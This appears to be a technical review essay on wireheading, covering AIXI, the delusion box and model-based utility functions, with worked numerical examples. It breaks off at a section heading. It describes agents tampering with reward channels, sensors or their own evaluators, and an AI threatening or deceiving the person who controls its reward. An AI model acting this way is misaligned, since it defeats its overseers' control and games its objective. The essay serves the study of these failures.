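# Wireheading and the split between reward evaluation and action selection in idealised agents

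## Rewards, utilities and the two parts of a maximising agent

An artificial agent wireheads when it raises a measured or computed value by interfering with the measurement or computation, instead of by achieving what the value should track. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points when its floor is clean wireheads if it edits the points total in its memory and leaves the dirt where it is.

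An ideal agent is usually described as calculating a number for each available action and taking the action with the highest number. This description seems to invite wireheading, since the agent might simply change the calculation. Tyler's *The Wirehead Problem* gives a simple example. A programmer wants a machine to find as many prime numbers as possible, and writes a goal that refers to a counter of the primes found so far. The machine can raise the counter by testing candidates for primality or by adding to it directly, which is far less work. Whether a maximising agent has any reason to take the shortcut depends on what it maximises, and people who argue about wireheading often have different quantities in mind.

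### Where the word comes from

The original wireheads were rats with electrodes in their brains. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) put them in a box with a large lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each press sent current through the electrode during a three-hour period, and the lever did nothing during a further thirty minutes. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, pressed frequently and for long periods while the current was on. At other sites, the current made no difference or the rats avoided it. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour, rats that endured more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than hungry rats did for food, and one animal that kept up more than 2,000 presses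 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. But rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a lot when they had the lever all day, so the popular picture of an insatiable animal fits only some electrode sites.

Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces the term to Larry Niven's novels, in which addicts run current into the pleasure centres of their brains. The term had reached artificial intelligence by April 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, listed it among the topics of a long text on how to build a benevolent AI.

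Usage has stayed loose since then. The Next Web (2021) applies the word to a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game and instead skidded in circles, collecting the same items over and over. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classify this as specification gaming instead, which seems right. Wireheading in the strict sense requires the agent to tamper with the scoring mechanism, whereas this program only exploited a flaw in the scoring rule that its designers had written.

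Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the comparison with the rats is exact only for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards. The rat's lever increased a reward signal, and a reinforcement-learning agent also has a reward signal that its actions might increase. An agent without a reward signal has no obvious equivalent of the pleasure centre, so one has to specify what that equivalent would be before asking whether the agent could wirehead.

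### The interaction loop and expected utility

Most of the theory uses one simple model, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out in a standard form. At each time step, the agent sends an action to the environment and receives a percept in return, such as a camera image or a line of text. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given step. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history.

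A policy in this sense covers every history the agent could meet, so it already includes whatever the agent would learn along the way. A program that improves with practice still follows a single policy, and it acts differently later because its history is longer.

The agent also needs beliefs, in the form of probabilities for the next percept given the history and the action, and a standard for preferring one course of events to another. In reinforcement learning, each percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. More generally, a utility function assigns a number to each history or state of the world, which puts different goods on one scale. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess machine whose owners also want it to play checkers, which requires settling how much of one game is worth how much of the other.

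Since actions have uncertain results, the agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up. Suppose the cleaning robot can sweep or mop, and the floor ends up either clean (utility 10) or dirty (utility 2). Sweeping gives a clean floor with probability 0.7, mopping with probability 0.4. Then:

Expected utility of sweeping = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

Expected utility of mopping = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

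An agent that maximises expected utility sweeps.

Over many steps the sum has to include the future. For a given policy, Everitt and colleagues write the value of taking action *a* after history *h* as

Q(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u*(*h*, *a*, *e*) + γ × V(*h*, *a*, *e*) ]

Here *e* is the percept the agent receives in response, and E is the average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The function *u* gives the utility of the history so far, and V is the expected value of continuing from there with the same policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Q and V are both value functions, meaning expected totals of future utility.

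Reinforcement learning is the special case in which *u* is the last reward received. Such an agent is a reward maximiser. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that receives its reward as an input. With any other *u*, the same equation describes an agent that may have a goal unrelated to reward.

### Five meanings of "value"

Talk of an agent "maximising its value" can refer to at least five things, and tampering means something different for each.

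Input tampering is wireheading by changing what reaches the agent's sensors or reward channel. Suppose a robot's reward is a number that a dirt sensor sends it every minute. The robot could interfere with the channel that carries the number, or it could block the sensor. Tyler gives the example of a machine meant to cool the planet that dips its thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Majha and colleagues add that faking an observation helps the agent only if the reward depends on that observation. If the environment sends the reward separately from the camera image, an agent that maximises reward gains nothing by doctoring the image.

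The utility function, by contrast, is a mathematical object, so nobody can tamper with it as they could with a thermostat. The function that gives 10 to clean floors and 2 to dirty ones stays the same whatever happens to the robot. But a different function can guide the robot from tomorrow on, and Everitt and colleagues model this by letting each action include a choice of utility function for the next step. The function also doesn't have to exist anywhere inside the machine. They note that in the standard model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, since one can always define a function that gives maximum utility exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. So we can't infer anything about an agent's internal workings merely from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour.

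Once a designer has written code that computes utility, someone or something can physically tamper with it by rewriting the code. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text through an interface with a bug. One string of text replaces the agent's utility function with the instruction "return 1", which gives every position the maximum score. Something roughly similar happened in Eurisko, a real program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and that could revise its own rules of judgement. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) retells an episode in which Eurisko changed those rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries. It then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

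The expected value of an option (7.6 in the sweeping example) depends on the probabilities as well as the utilities, so an agent can inflate it without changing the utility code. Changing the 0.7 to 1 raises the expected value of sweeping to 10. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning agent whose reward depends on how tidy it believes the room to be, and which overwrites the belief in its memory with whichever belief earns the most reward.

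The last of these is the stored number, the memory entry that holds the result. Tyler's prime counter is an example. Eurisko again provides a real case. One of its rules only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which raised its own rating. The rule left the routine that computed the ratings intact but corrupted the record that the routine used.

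Evaluator tampering includes changes to the governing utility function, the code that computes it and the number that code outputs. The distinction from input tampering matters in practice because sealing the sensors and the reward channel does not protect the code.

It also matters for the theory, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the robot has a third option: overwrite the memory entry that holds its score with one million, and leave the floor dirty. Under the utility function above, a dirty floor is worth 2 whatever number is in the entry, so the robot chooses sweeping, which is worth 7.6. If the designer had instead defined utility as the number in that entry, overwriting would be worth a million and the robot would choose it. Both robots "maximise their computed value" in the loose sense of the phrase, but only the second wireheads, because its utility depends on the memory entry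 rather than on the floor.

### Evaluator and selector

The agent in the opening question has two parts, an evaluator and a selector. In a built machine, the evaluator is the part, if any, that computes how good an option or outcome is. The selector is the part, if any, that uses the evaluator's output to pick an action.

Many real programs fit this description. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) breaks an agent into components in much this way: a utility function and a set of beliefs feed a value function, and the policy picks actions to make the value high. The division varies between designs. A model-based agent keeps an explicit model of its environment and plans with it, so its evaluator includes the model, the utility function and the planning. A model-free agent learns only an estimate of how much reward each available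 action will bring. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, is model-free. Its evaluator is a large neural network, and its selector does little more than find the highest estimate in a short list.

The mathematics does not require any of this, though. It defines an optimal policy as one that achieves the highest expected utility. This specifies what the agent does after each history, but not how a machine produces those actions. One machine could compute expected utilities and compare them, while another might produce the same actions by a different method, and both would be optimal under the definition.

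The question about changing the computation contains three separate questions. The first is whether a machine that maximises expected utility must contain an evaluator at all. Welch argues that it must, because every maximiser is two machines. The argument has to cover all possible machines, since examples of machines with evaluators are easy to find but don't show that every maximiser needs one.

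In Eurisko, the evaluator was separate enough from the rest of the program that the agent could alter it and still have a working selector. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat eventually fixed this by moving the reward function's code out of the part of the program that Eurisko could modify. The boundary is much less clear in a trained neural network, because a model-free agent may build an implicit model of its environment while learning to estimate value, and the same network then holds both its knowledge and its value estimates.

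In the formal setting, an agent "wants" to alter its evaluator if it ranks the alteration above its other options. The literature is divided on whether it would. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that, with some exceptions, almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems from corruption". Yampolskiy, surveying the field five years later, knew that many people expected such machines to choose not to wirehead, but concluded that the problem was unsolved for rational self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity.

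## AIXI, an agent that receives its reward as an input

AIXI is a reward maximiser that can learn about any environment a computer program could describe. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Nobody can run it, but its definition specifies both the agent's goal and how it forms beliefs, so one can work out from the formula when it would wirehead.

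### The equation, from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI on one line:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [ *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Here *a* is an action, *o* an observation, *r* a reward, *k* the current step and *m* the last step of the agent's life. The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The final sum covers every program *q* that prints exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ when a fixed computer, the reference machine, runs it on the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ.

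Each *q* takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, so it is a complete guess about how the environment works. AIXI learns by permanently dropping a program from the sum once the program predicts a percept that differs from the one AIXI receives. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

A program *q* has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler programs count for more, but every program that fits the record keeps some weight.

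The expression in square brackets is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. AIXI receives these rewards as part of its percepts, and the formula does not calculate what they should be.

The remaining operators, max and Σ, alternate because AIXI sees each percept before it chooses its next action. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come back, and each max picks the best action given the percepts up to that point. Hutter compares this with the way a game-playing program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's. The outermost arg max returns the best action rather than its value. AIXI takes that action, receives a percept and repeats the calculation.

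Suppose a robot has two steps left and two possible actions, sweeping the floor and pressing an unfamiliar switch. Suppose also that only two programs fit its history (AIXI would weigh infinitely many). Sweeping earns 1 under both programs. Pressing the switch earns nothing under the first, which is 100 bits long, and 10 under the second, which is 102 bits long. The second program has a quarter of the first one's weight, so the first has probability 0.8 and the second has probability 0.2.

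If the robot sweeps first, it earns 1 and learns nothing, because both programs predicted that. On the second step, sweeping is worth 1 and the switch is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it presses the switch. If it presses the switch first, it finds out which program is right and can act on that:

Value of sweeping first = 1 + max(1, 0.2 × 10) = 3

Value of pressing first = 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4.8

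AIXI presses the switch. The best fixed plan, pressing twice whatever the first percept is, is worth 4. Being able to change course after the first percept adds 0.8.

In this example, the switch might increase the reward by starting a second broom or by connecting the reward wire to the battery. AIXI's calculation is the same either way, because only the predicted rewards enter the formula.

### What each assumption does

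Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't reach, so nothing in the environment, including the effects of AIXI's own actions, can alter AIXI's calculation. But the environment writes the reward and AIXI's actions influence the environment, so the model still allows input tampering. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating him.

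AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself isn't. A program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but no program can determine in general when that has happened. Since AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, none of them contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment includes a second AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class that the first one considers, so proofs that assume it is in that class no longer apply. For the same reason, AIXI can't discover itself. It could learn about a robot body, a camera and the wiring between them, as long as these follow computable rules, but it could never identify any of them as the place where its own maximisation happens. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent extension of the theory removes this limit for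 agents of a different design.

With unlimited computation, AIXI compares every possible way of acting up to its horizon, so it does not miss any form of tampering that would increase its reward under its hypotheses. It also has no reason to take shortcuts in the calculation, which uses none of its time or resources.

Hutter further assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between zero and a fixed maximum. The maximum limits how much AIXI can gain by tampering. If the maximum is 10 per step, a robot that earns 9 per step without tampering and has 100 steps left can gain at most 100 by seizing the reward channel, and a robot that already earns 10 can gain nothing. Hutter explains that the reward is part of the percept because humans will eventually be the agent's environment and want to dictate what is good. The drawback is that the trainers' control over the agent then depends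 on a signal that the agent's actions can alter.

The designer chooses the horizon and the reference machine. A short horizon rules out any tampering that takes longer than the horizon to set up. The reference machine fixes the length of each program in bits, and therefore how probable AIXI considers it. This can change which action AIXI chooses, although Hutter treats the dependence as slight because changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant. Suppose another machine needs 105 bits instead of 102 for the program in which the switch produces reward. The probability of that program falls from 0.2 to about 0.03, and the expected total reward is about 1.6 for pressing first and 2 for sweeping twice. AIXI then sweeps both times and never learns what the switch does.

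AIXI may never find an opportunity to wirehead, even if one exists. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements agents of this kind in small simulated worlds, lists the general problem among the known flaws of AIXI, which can perform poorly with certain initial weights and explores too little to become optimal even in the long run.

### Seizing the reward channel

Heinisch's 2012 forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an AIXI that receives reward whenever a person, Bob, presses a button. AIXI could do what Bob wants, but it could also threaten him, deceive him or replace him with someone more compliant. If a box computes the reward instead and displays it on a screen, AIXI could reprogram the box. In AIXI's formula, each of these options is just a sequence of actions that high rewards may follow, so AIXI chooses the one with the highest expected total reward.

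Hutter's 2012 article considers a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines its physical condition with feedback from teachers. He says the robot might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He answers "likely no" to whether it would take "drugs", his name for hacking the reward system, because it would die and its long-term reward would be small.

Hutter's answer depends on the drug's side effects. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that can illustrate this. One action safely gives a reward of 1 at each step. The other gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction each time. Later rewards count for less, with step *t* weighted by 2^(−*t*). Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If we think of the risky action as a drug,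 the agent does better to abstain. But if the drug didn't kill, taking it would be worth 2, and AIXI would take it every time. Hutter's answer also requires that rewards are never negative, because an agent that can expect only negative rewards does better by dying.

AIXI can't represent a change to its own maximisation. Suppose the robot contains a chip labelled "AIXI", and consider the action of burning the chip. A program *q* predicts which percepts will follow, perhaps a dark camera and no reward. Yet the formula still has a max at every later step, so every branch of the calculation has AIXI choosing the best available actions even after the chip is gone. AIXI would avoid burning the chip if it predicted low rewards afterwards, but its calculation can't include any harm from losing its own judgement or any benefit from corrupting its maximisation.

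The formula can still be split into an evaluator and a selector. The weighted sums give each action a value, and the arg max picks one. But these are parts of one expression, and the work can be divided in other ways. According to *From AGI to ASI*, recent results show that most of AIXI's work could in principle be moved into the part that predicts. Self-AIXI, a variant that Wyeth and Hutter describe, predicts its own future actions as well as the environment, and plans only one step ahead.

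### The puppy and the photograph

A 2011 online discussion of AIXI used the example of a robot with a camera and a function that gives a high score whenever the camera shows a happy puppy. In the laboratory, the robot can only follow the puppy around or not. If it has a printer and some tape, it can also print a picture of a happy puppy and tape it to the camera.

Suppose the robot scores 1 for each minute in which the image shows a happy puppy. If it ignores the puppy, a happy puppy is in view 5% of the time. If it follows the puppy, this rises to 70%. Printing and taping the picture takes ten minutes, during which the robot scores nothing, and after that the picture is always in view.

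| Option | Score over 20 minutes | Score over 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the puppy | 1 | 5 |
| Follow the puppy | 14 | 70 |
| Tape a picture to the camera | 10 | 90 |

With these payoffs, taping the picture beats following the puppy once the robot plans more than about 33 minutes ahead. A robot that plans 20 minutes ahead therefore follows the puppy, while one that plans 100 minutes ahead tapes the picture.

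This robot isn't strictly AIXI, because it computes its score from the image, whereas AIXI receives its reward alongside the image. Hutter's notation makes the two easy to confuse because *r*(*x*) looks like a score for the percept *x*, but *r* only picks out the part of the percept that already contains the reward. If a trainer sends the reward by radio, AIXI would do better to tamper with the radio than the lens. The example does fit AIXI if we count the image-scoring program as part of the environment. AIXI could then increase its reward by taping the picture or hacking the scoring program.

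One participant in the discussion objected that a maximiser gains nothing by changing its function. For example, when a program searches for a proof of a theorem, switching to an easier theorem is not one of its options. The objection is right about changing the function, but the robot with the tape changes its input instead.

The more serious objection was that nobody had formally modelled AIXI as a physical machine, so the claim that it would wirehead rested on a plausibility argument. The reply was that AIXI by definition takes the option with the highest expected reward, so it will alter its input if it can and if doing so gives a higher expected reward.

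The reply succeeds in the puppy case because the camera, the printer and the tape all lie outside the agent, even in Hutter's model. A program can therefore describe them, and the preference follows without any theory of AIXI's hardware. The reply doesn't establish that a real robot would come to believe that taping works. It also doesn't answer the objection once the tampering reaches the machinery that does the calculating.

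In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter observed that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of making AIXI part of its world fails. They studied that version of AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts. They proved that in an environment where every percept copies the preceding action, there are some sequences of actions for which the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. The result is about prediction, so it doesn't settle whether a physical AIXI would tamper with itself.

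### Replacing the reward with a utility function

Heinisch proposes removing the reward from the percept and replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation with a utility function, *u*(*a*₁*o*₁…*a*ₘ*o*ₘ), which assigns one number to the whole history of actions and observations. The original AIXI is the special case in which the observations include rewards and *u* adds them up. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser uses the same idea.

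With a suitable *u*, AIXI no longer has a reason to threaten Bob for the sake of his button. The designer specifies *u* in advance, and the agent uses it to evaluate the futures it predicts. *u* can also depend on the agent's actions. For the puppy robot, it might count the minutes with a happy puppy in the image and subtract 1,000 if the robot ever tapes anything to its camera. Over 100 minutes, taping then scores −910 and following the puppy scores 70, so the robot follows the puppy.

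Heinisch calls this approach strictly safer than using rewards, but also strictly harder, because the designer has to describe the valued patterns beforehand. The claim about safety seems too strong, because the function's only inputs are actions and observations. A robot that loses points for taping a picture to its camera can prop one up in front of it instead. The designer can penalise that too, but then has to anticipate the next trick. The delusion box, an imagined device that alters what reaches the agent's sensors, works through the same weakness. One commenter on the post made the general point that a machine with only sensory data has trouble telling real utility from apparent utility.

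Another proposal followed in December 2012. It makes utility depend on the program *q* and the agent's actions instead of on the observations. Together, a program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens in a hypothetical world, including what no sensor picks up. The reward sum disappears, and the last part of the equation becomes

Σ(*q*) *u*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) × 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

If *q* describes a world in which the puppy has wandered off and a photograph covers the lens, *u* can be zero even though the image shows a puppy, in which case the robot gains nothing from the photograph.

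Mathematically, a utility function over histories can reproduce any choice that the second proposal leads to. Suppose a history fits two programs, one with a real puppy (probability 0.75, utility 100) and one with a photograph (probability 0.25, utility 0). The average utility is 75, so a designer who assigned 75 directly to that history would get the same behaviour. The same averaging works for every history.

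The designer must now judge possible worlds instead of streams of images. That is closer to what the designer cares about, but it requires a function that can recognise a puppy inside an arbitrary program. If two programs always print the same percepts and differ only in whether the puppy is real, no evidence can distinguish them, so their relative weight depends only on the initial weights. And if the real world is too complex for any program in the class, *u* evaluates only programs that happen to predict the percepts well.

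In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter cite the December proposal among several earlier suggestions and give what they believe is the first rigorous treatment of general utility functions for AIXI. Their treatment has to handle programs that stop printing percepts partway through. Ordinary AIXI counts the missing rewards as zero, but a general utility function has no such default. The designer can treat the break as the agent's death and assign a utility to the shortened history, or treat the rest of the history as unknown. The choice matters for safety because a function that rated shortened histories highly would give the agent a reason to cause its own death.

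### AIXItl and the return of hardware

None of these agents has a physical evaluator, because nothing physical does the calculating. A version that could run on a computer would need one. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most *l* bits and lets each compute for at most *t* steps per cycle. Hutter gives its computation time as on the order of *t* × 2^*l* and claims that it is more intelligent than any other agent within the bounds *t* and *l*. It is still far from practical, since 2^*l* exceeds 10^30 for *l* = 100.

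In AIXItl, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl considers only programs proven never to overestimate this reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. So it has a recognisable evaluator, which produces the estimates, and a recognisable selector, which compares them. On a real computer, the estimates would be stored in memory.

Heinisch notes that the hardware of any such approximation is part of the environment, and that a powerful agent has to consider how its actions may affect its own code and data. A commenter went further and argued that every machine of this kind will wirehead if it is able to and can learn that doing so increases its reward, because some part of it has to compute the measure that guides its behaviour.

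This treats two kinds of memory as one. Suppose the reward reaches AIXItl through one memory cell, and AIXItl stores its ratings in others. Writing 10 into the reward cell raises the reward that the agent receives, which is what it maximises. Writing 10 into the cell that holds the rating for sweeping only makes the agent more likely to sweep, which lowers its reward whenever sweeping is the worse option. A reward maximiser that understood its own hardware would therefore have reason to tamper with the reward cell and to leave the ratings alone.

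AIXItl might not understand its hardware that well. Its definition still places it outside the environment, and a candidate that computes for *t* steps can't simulate all of AIXItl, which needs far more steps. AIXItl could therefore damage its ratings by accident.

Cruder approximations of AIXI can run on real computers. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Aslanides put an approximate agent in a small maze with a tile that makes every later percept maximally rewarding. The agent looked for the ordinary source of reward until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

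Majha and colleagues extended this demonstration to other kinds of tile, in grids from 7 to 20 squares wide. One tile replaced the reward with a number of about 10^16. Others changed the rule that assigns rewards, or made the agent see gold wherever it went. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use these tiles, but with a long enough horizon they used them consistently. The agents had little to discover, because they knew everything about the grid's layout from the start except the location of the ordinary reward. Every tile acted on the percepts or on the rules that produce them. None let an agent rewrite the ratings in its own planner, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would do that.

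## The delusion box, and utilities defined over a model of the world

An agent that scores its own observations can raise the score by falsifying them, even if the observations contain no reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box. They offered it to four agents that value different things, and argued that three of them would use it constantly.

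### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment holds the things a designer cares about, such as a floor that needs cleaning. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It takes each observation that the inner environment sends, applies a function *d*, and passes on the result:

Observation received = *d*(observation sent)

The agent chooses *d* through its actions, each of which includes a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged. If the agent then programs the box to output a picture of a clean floor, it sees a clean floor from then on, whatever the state of the real floor.

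The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the box's existence a probability, P(DB), that is high enough for their argument. AIXI might not explore that much. At this stage nothing can change the agent's own code, so the box allows input tampering but not evaluator tampering.

All four agents choose actions much as AIXI does. They differ in their utility functions and in the future steps they count.

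| Agent | Utility after history *h* | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | A fixed number of coming steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of coming steps, equally |
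| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*) | One step in the distant future |

Here ρ(*h*) is the total prior probability of all environments that fit the history. The knowledge-seeking agent acts to make this total small, so it looks for observations that rule out as many environments as possible.

### When the box pays

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. It can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 if there is a box and at least 0 if there isn't:

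Value of using the box ≥ P(DB) × 1

If it doesn't try, it gets r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't:

Value of not using the box ≤ P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

Using the box is certainly better once the first bound exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1, so the condition is

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At P(DB) = 0.7, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and not using it is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The threshold is higher for an agent that already does well, about 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9. For r̄ = 1, no probability is high enough, because the box can't increase the agent's reward.

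The agent may switch well before the threshold. The bounds assume the worst case for the box, in which an agent without one earns 0 by trying to use it and 1 by not trying. If an agent would earn 0.5 either way when there is no box, it loses nothing by trying, and any probability above zero that there is a box is enough to make it switch.

Statement 2 extends the claim to the goal-seeking agent. Suppose a cleaning robot meets its goal once its camera has shown a clean floor for three steps, and that meeting the goal by cleaning takes ten steps. The box can supply the three images immediately. Since each step of delay halves the utility, using the box is worth at least P(DB) × 2^(−3) and cleaning at most 2^(−10). The robot therefore uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

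The threshold is this low mainly because each step of delay halves the utility. If each step reduced it by 1% instead, P(DB) would have to exceed 0.99^7, or about 93%. The agent would still end up using the box if exploration made it that confident.

In Statement 3, each wrong prediction by the prediction-seeking agent eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors in learning an environment with prior probability ρ(*q*). Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 2^(−1000), while all the environments with a delusion box have a combined probability of 2^(−20). The agent then needs about 20 errors to become convinced there is a box, and about 1,000 to learn how the inner environment works. It therefore finds the box first and programs it to output something easy to predict, such as a permanently blank screen.

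Statement 4 is that the knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. Suppose four environments fit the history so far, each with a prior probability of 0.1. All contain a box, and they differ only in what lies behind a closed door. If the agent programs the box to show an invented scene, it learns nothing, because it already knows what the box will show. All four environments predict that scene, so ρ(*h*) stays at 0.4 and the utility is −0.4. If the agent opens the door and looks, three of the four environments are ruled out, and the utility rises to −0.1.

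This statement covers only a fully informed version of the agent, which knows the true environment and so can predict the results of its actions. It still scores histories by how much they would teach a learner. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, but their argument doesn't establish this. They present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Statement 1 follows from little more than the algebra above if we assume the agent believes in the box, but the arguments for Statements 3 and 4 are less rigorous.

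The reinforcement-learning agent can use the delusion box to replace its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it can still see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they no longer receive accurate information about the world.

Replacing rewards with a utility function does not by itself prevent wireheading. The goal-seeking agent receives no reward and has a fixed utility function, but it still wireheads because that function depends only on its observations.

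Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. When they also let the environment rewrite the agents' code, the reinforcement-learning agent comes to resemble one that only tries to survive. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) replied that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised, and that designers need a method that works for many kinds of agent. For example, a robot that only seeks knowledge might carefully examine the dirt on the floor, but it would have no reason to clean it up.

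### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard starts from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of the world rather than from what he can see. If he watches a film, he sees false images, but he knows they are make-believe, so they don't change his beliefs about the dogs.

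He turns this into a definition with two steps. First, the agent infers a model of the environment from its history. It picks the program *q* that maximises

P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

The first factor is the probability that the program would produce the history, and the second is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The chosen model has internal variables, including some that stand for things the agent can't observe.

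In the second step, the agent computes utility from those variables. It usually can't be certain of their values, *z*, so it averages over them:

*u*(*h*) = Σ(*z*) P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

The model depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, and those actions include programming the box to show a clean floor. In a model that includes the box, the program causes the image, so the image is no evidence that the floor is clean.

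When the puppy robot was scored on the image over 100 minutes, taping a photograph to its camera earned 90 and following the puppy earned 70. Its utility could instead count the minutes in which, according to its model, a real happy puppy is in front of the camera. Once the photograph covers the lens, the robot can no longer follow the puppy, and the chance that the puppy is in front of the camera falls to 5%. Taping is then worth 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, and following is still worth 70.

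The second of Hibbard's own two examples concerns an abstract variable with two values, which we can think of as a lamp that is on or off. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and then takes a new state at random. At each step the robot guesses the lamp's next state, and a correct guess is worth 1. The robot can also switch on a delusion box that replaces its view of the lamp with a picture of its choice.

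If the robot leaves the box off, it can predict the lamp with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it never sees the lamp, and each guess has an even chance of matching the lamp. But if we had defined a correct guess as one that matches what the robot *sees*, the robot could guess "on", have the box show a lit lamp, and be right every time.

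| What the guess has to match | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the robot's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises the first kind of utility keeps the box on, and one that maximises the second leaves it off. The second row shows Hibbard's result.

In his other example, the environment has three binary variables. The agent can see two of them, and its utility depends on the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but at every step there is a 1% chance that the pattern breaks, so old observations gradually become useless. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't use the box. He is less certain that the agent will find that model. A small program checked 1,458 candidate sets of rules and found only one that fits, apart from a trivial rearrangement. But he concedes that coincidences in the data could lead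 the agent to any of infinitely many others. He also says his case rests on examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

The examples combine two separate effects. When utility is defined over the model, a false observation no longer raises it. Using the box also deprives these agents of true observations that would have helped them choose. Only the first effect is general. If the lamp changed at random on every step, the robot would score 0.5 with the box on or off. Hibbard notes a similar exception for deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs to observe. In such cases the agent has no reason to use the box or to avoid it.

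### Why the delusion drops out

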